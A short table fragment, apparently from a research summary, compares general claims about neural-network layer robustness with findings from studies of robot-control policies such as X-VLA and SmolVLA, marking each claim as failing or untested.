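| A residual network usually survives the loss of one block | X-VLA failed after the loss of any layer, while SmolVLA was more robust | Fails in some policies |
| Robust layers often fail when reset together | The robot-arm study reset one layer at a time | Untested |
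| Damage to one layer can affect some classes much more than others | The swing-up study did not score its sub-goals separately | Untested for successive sub-goals |
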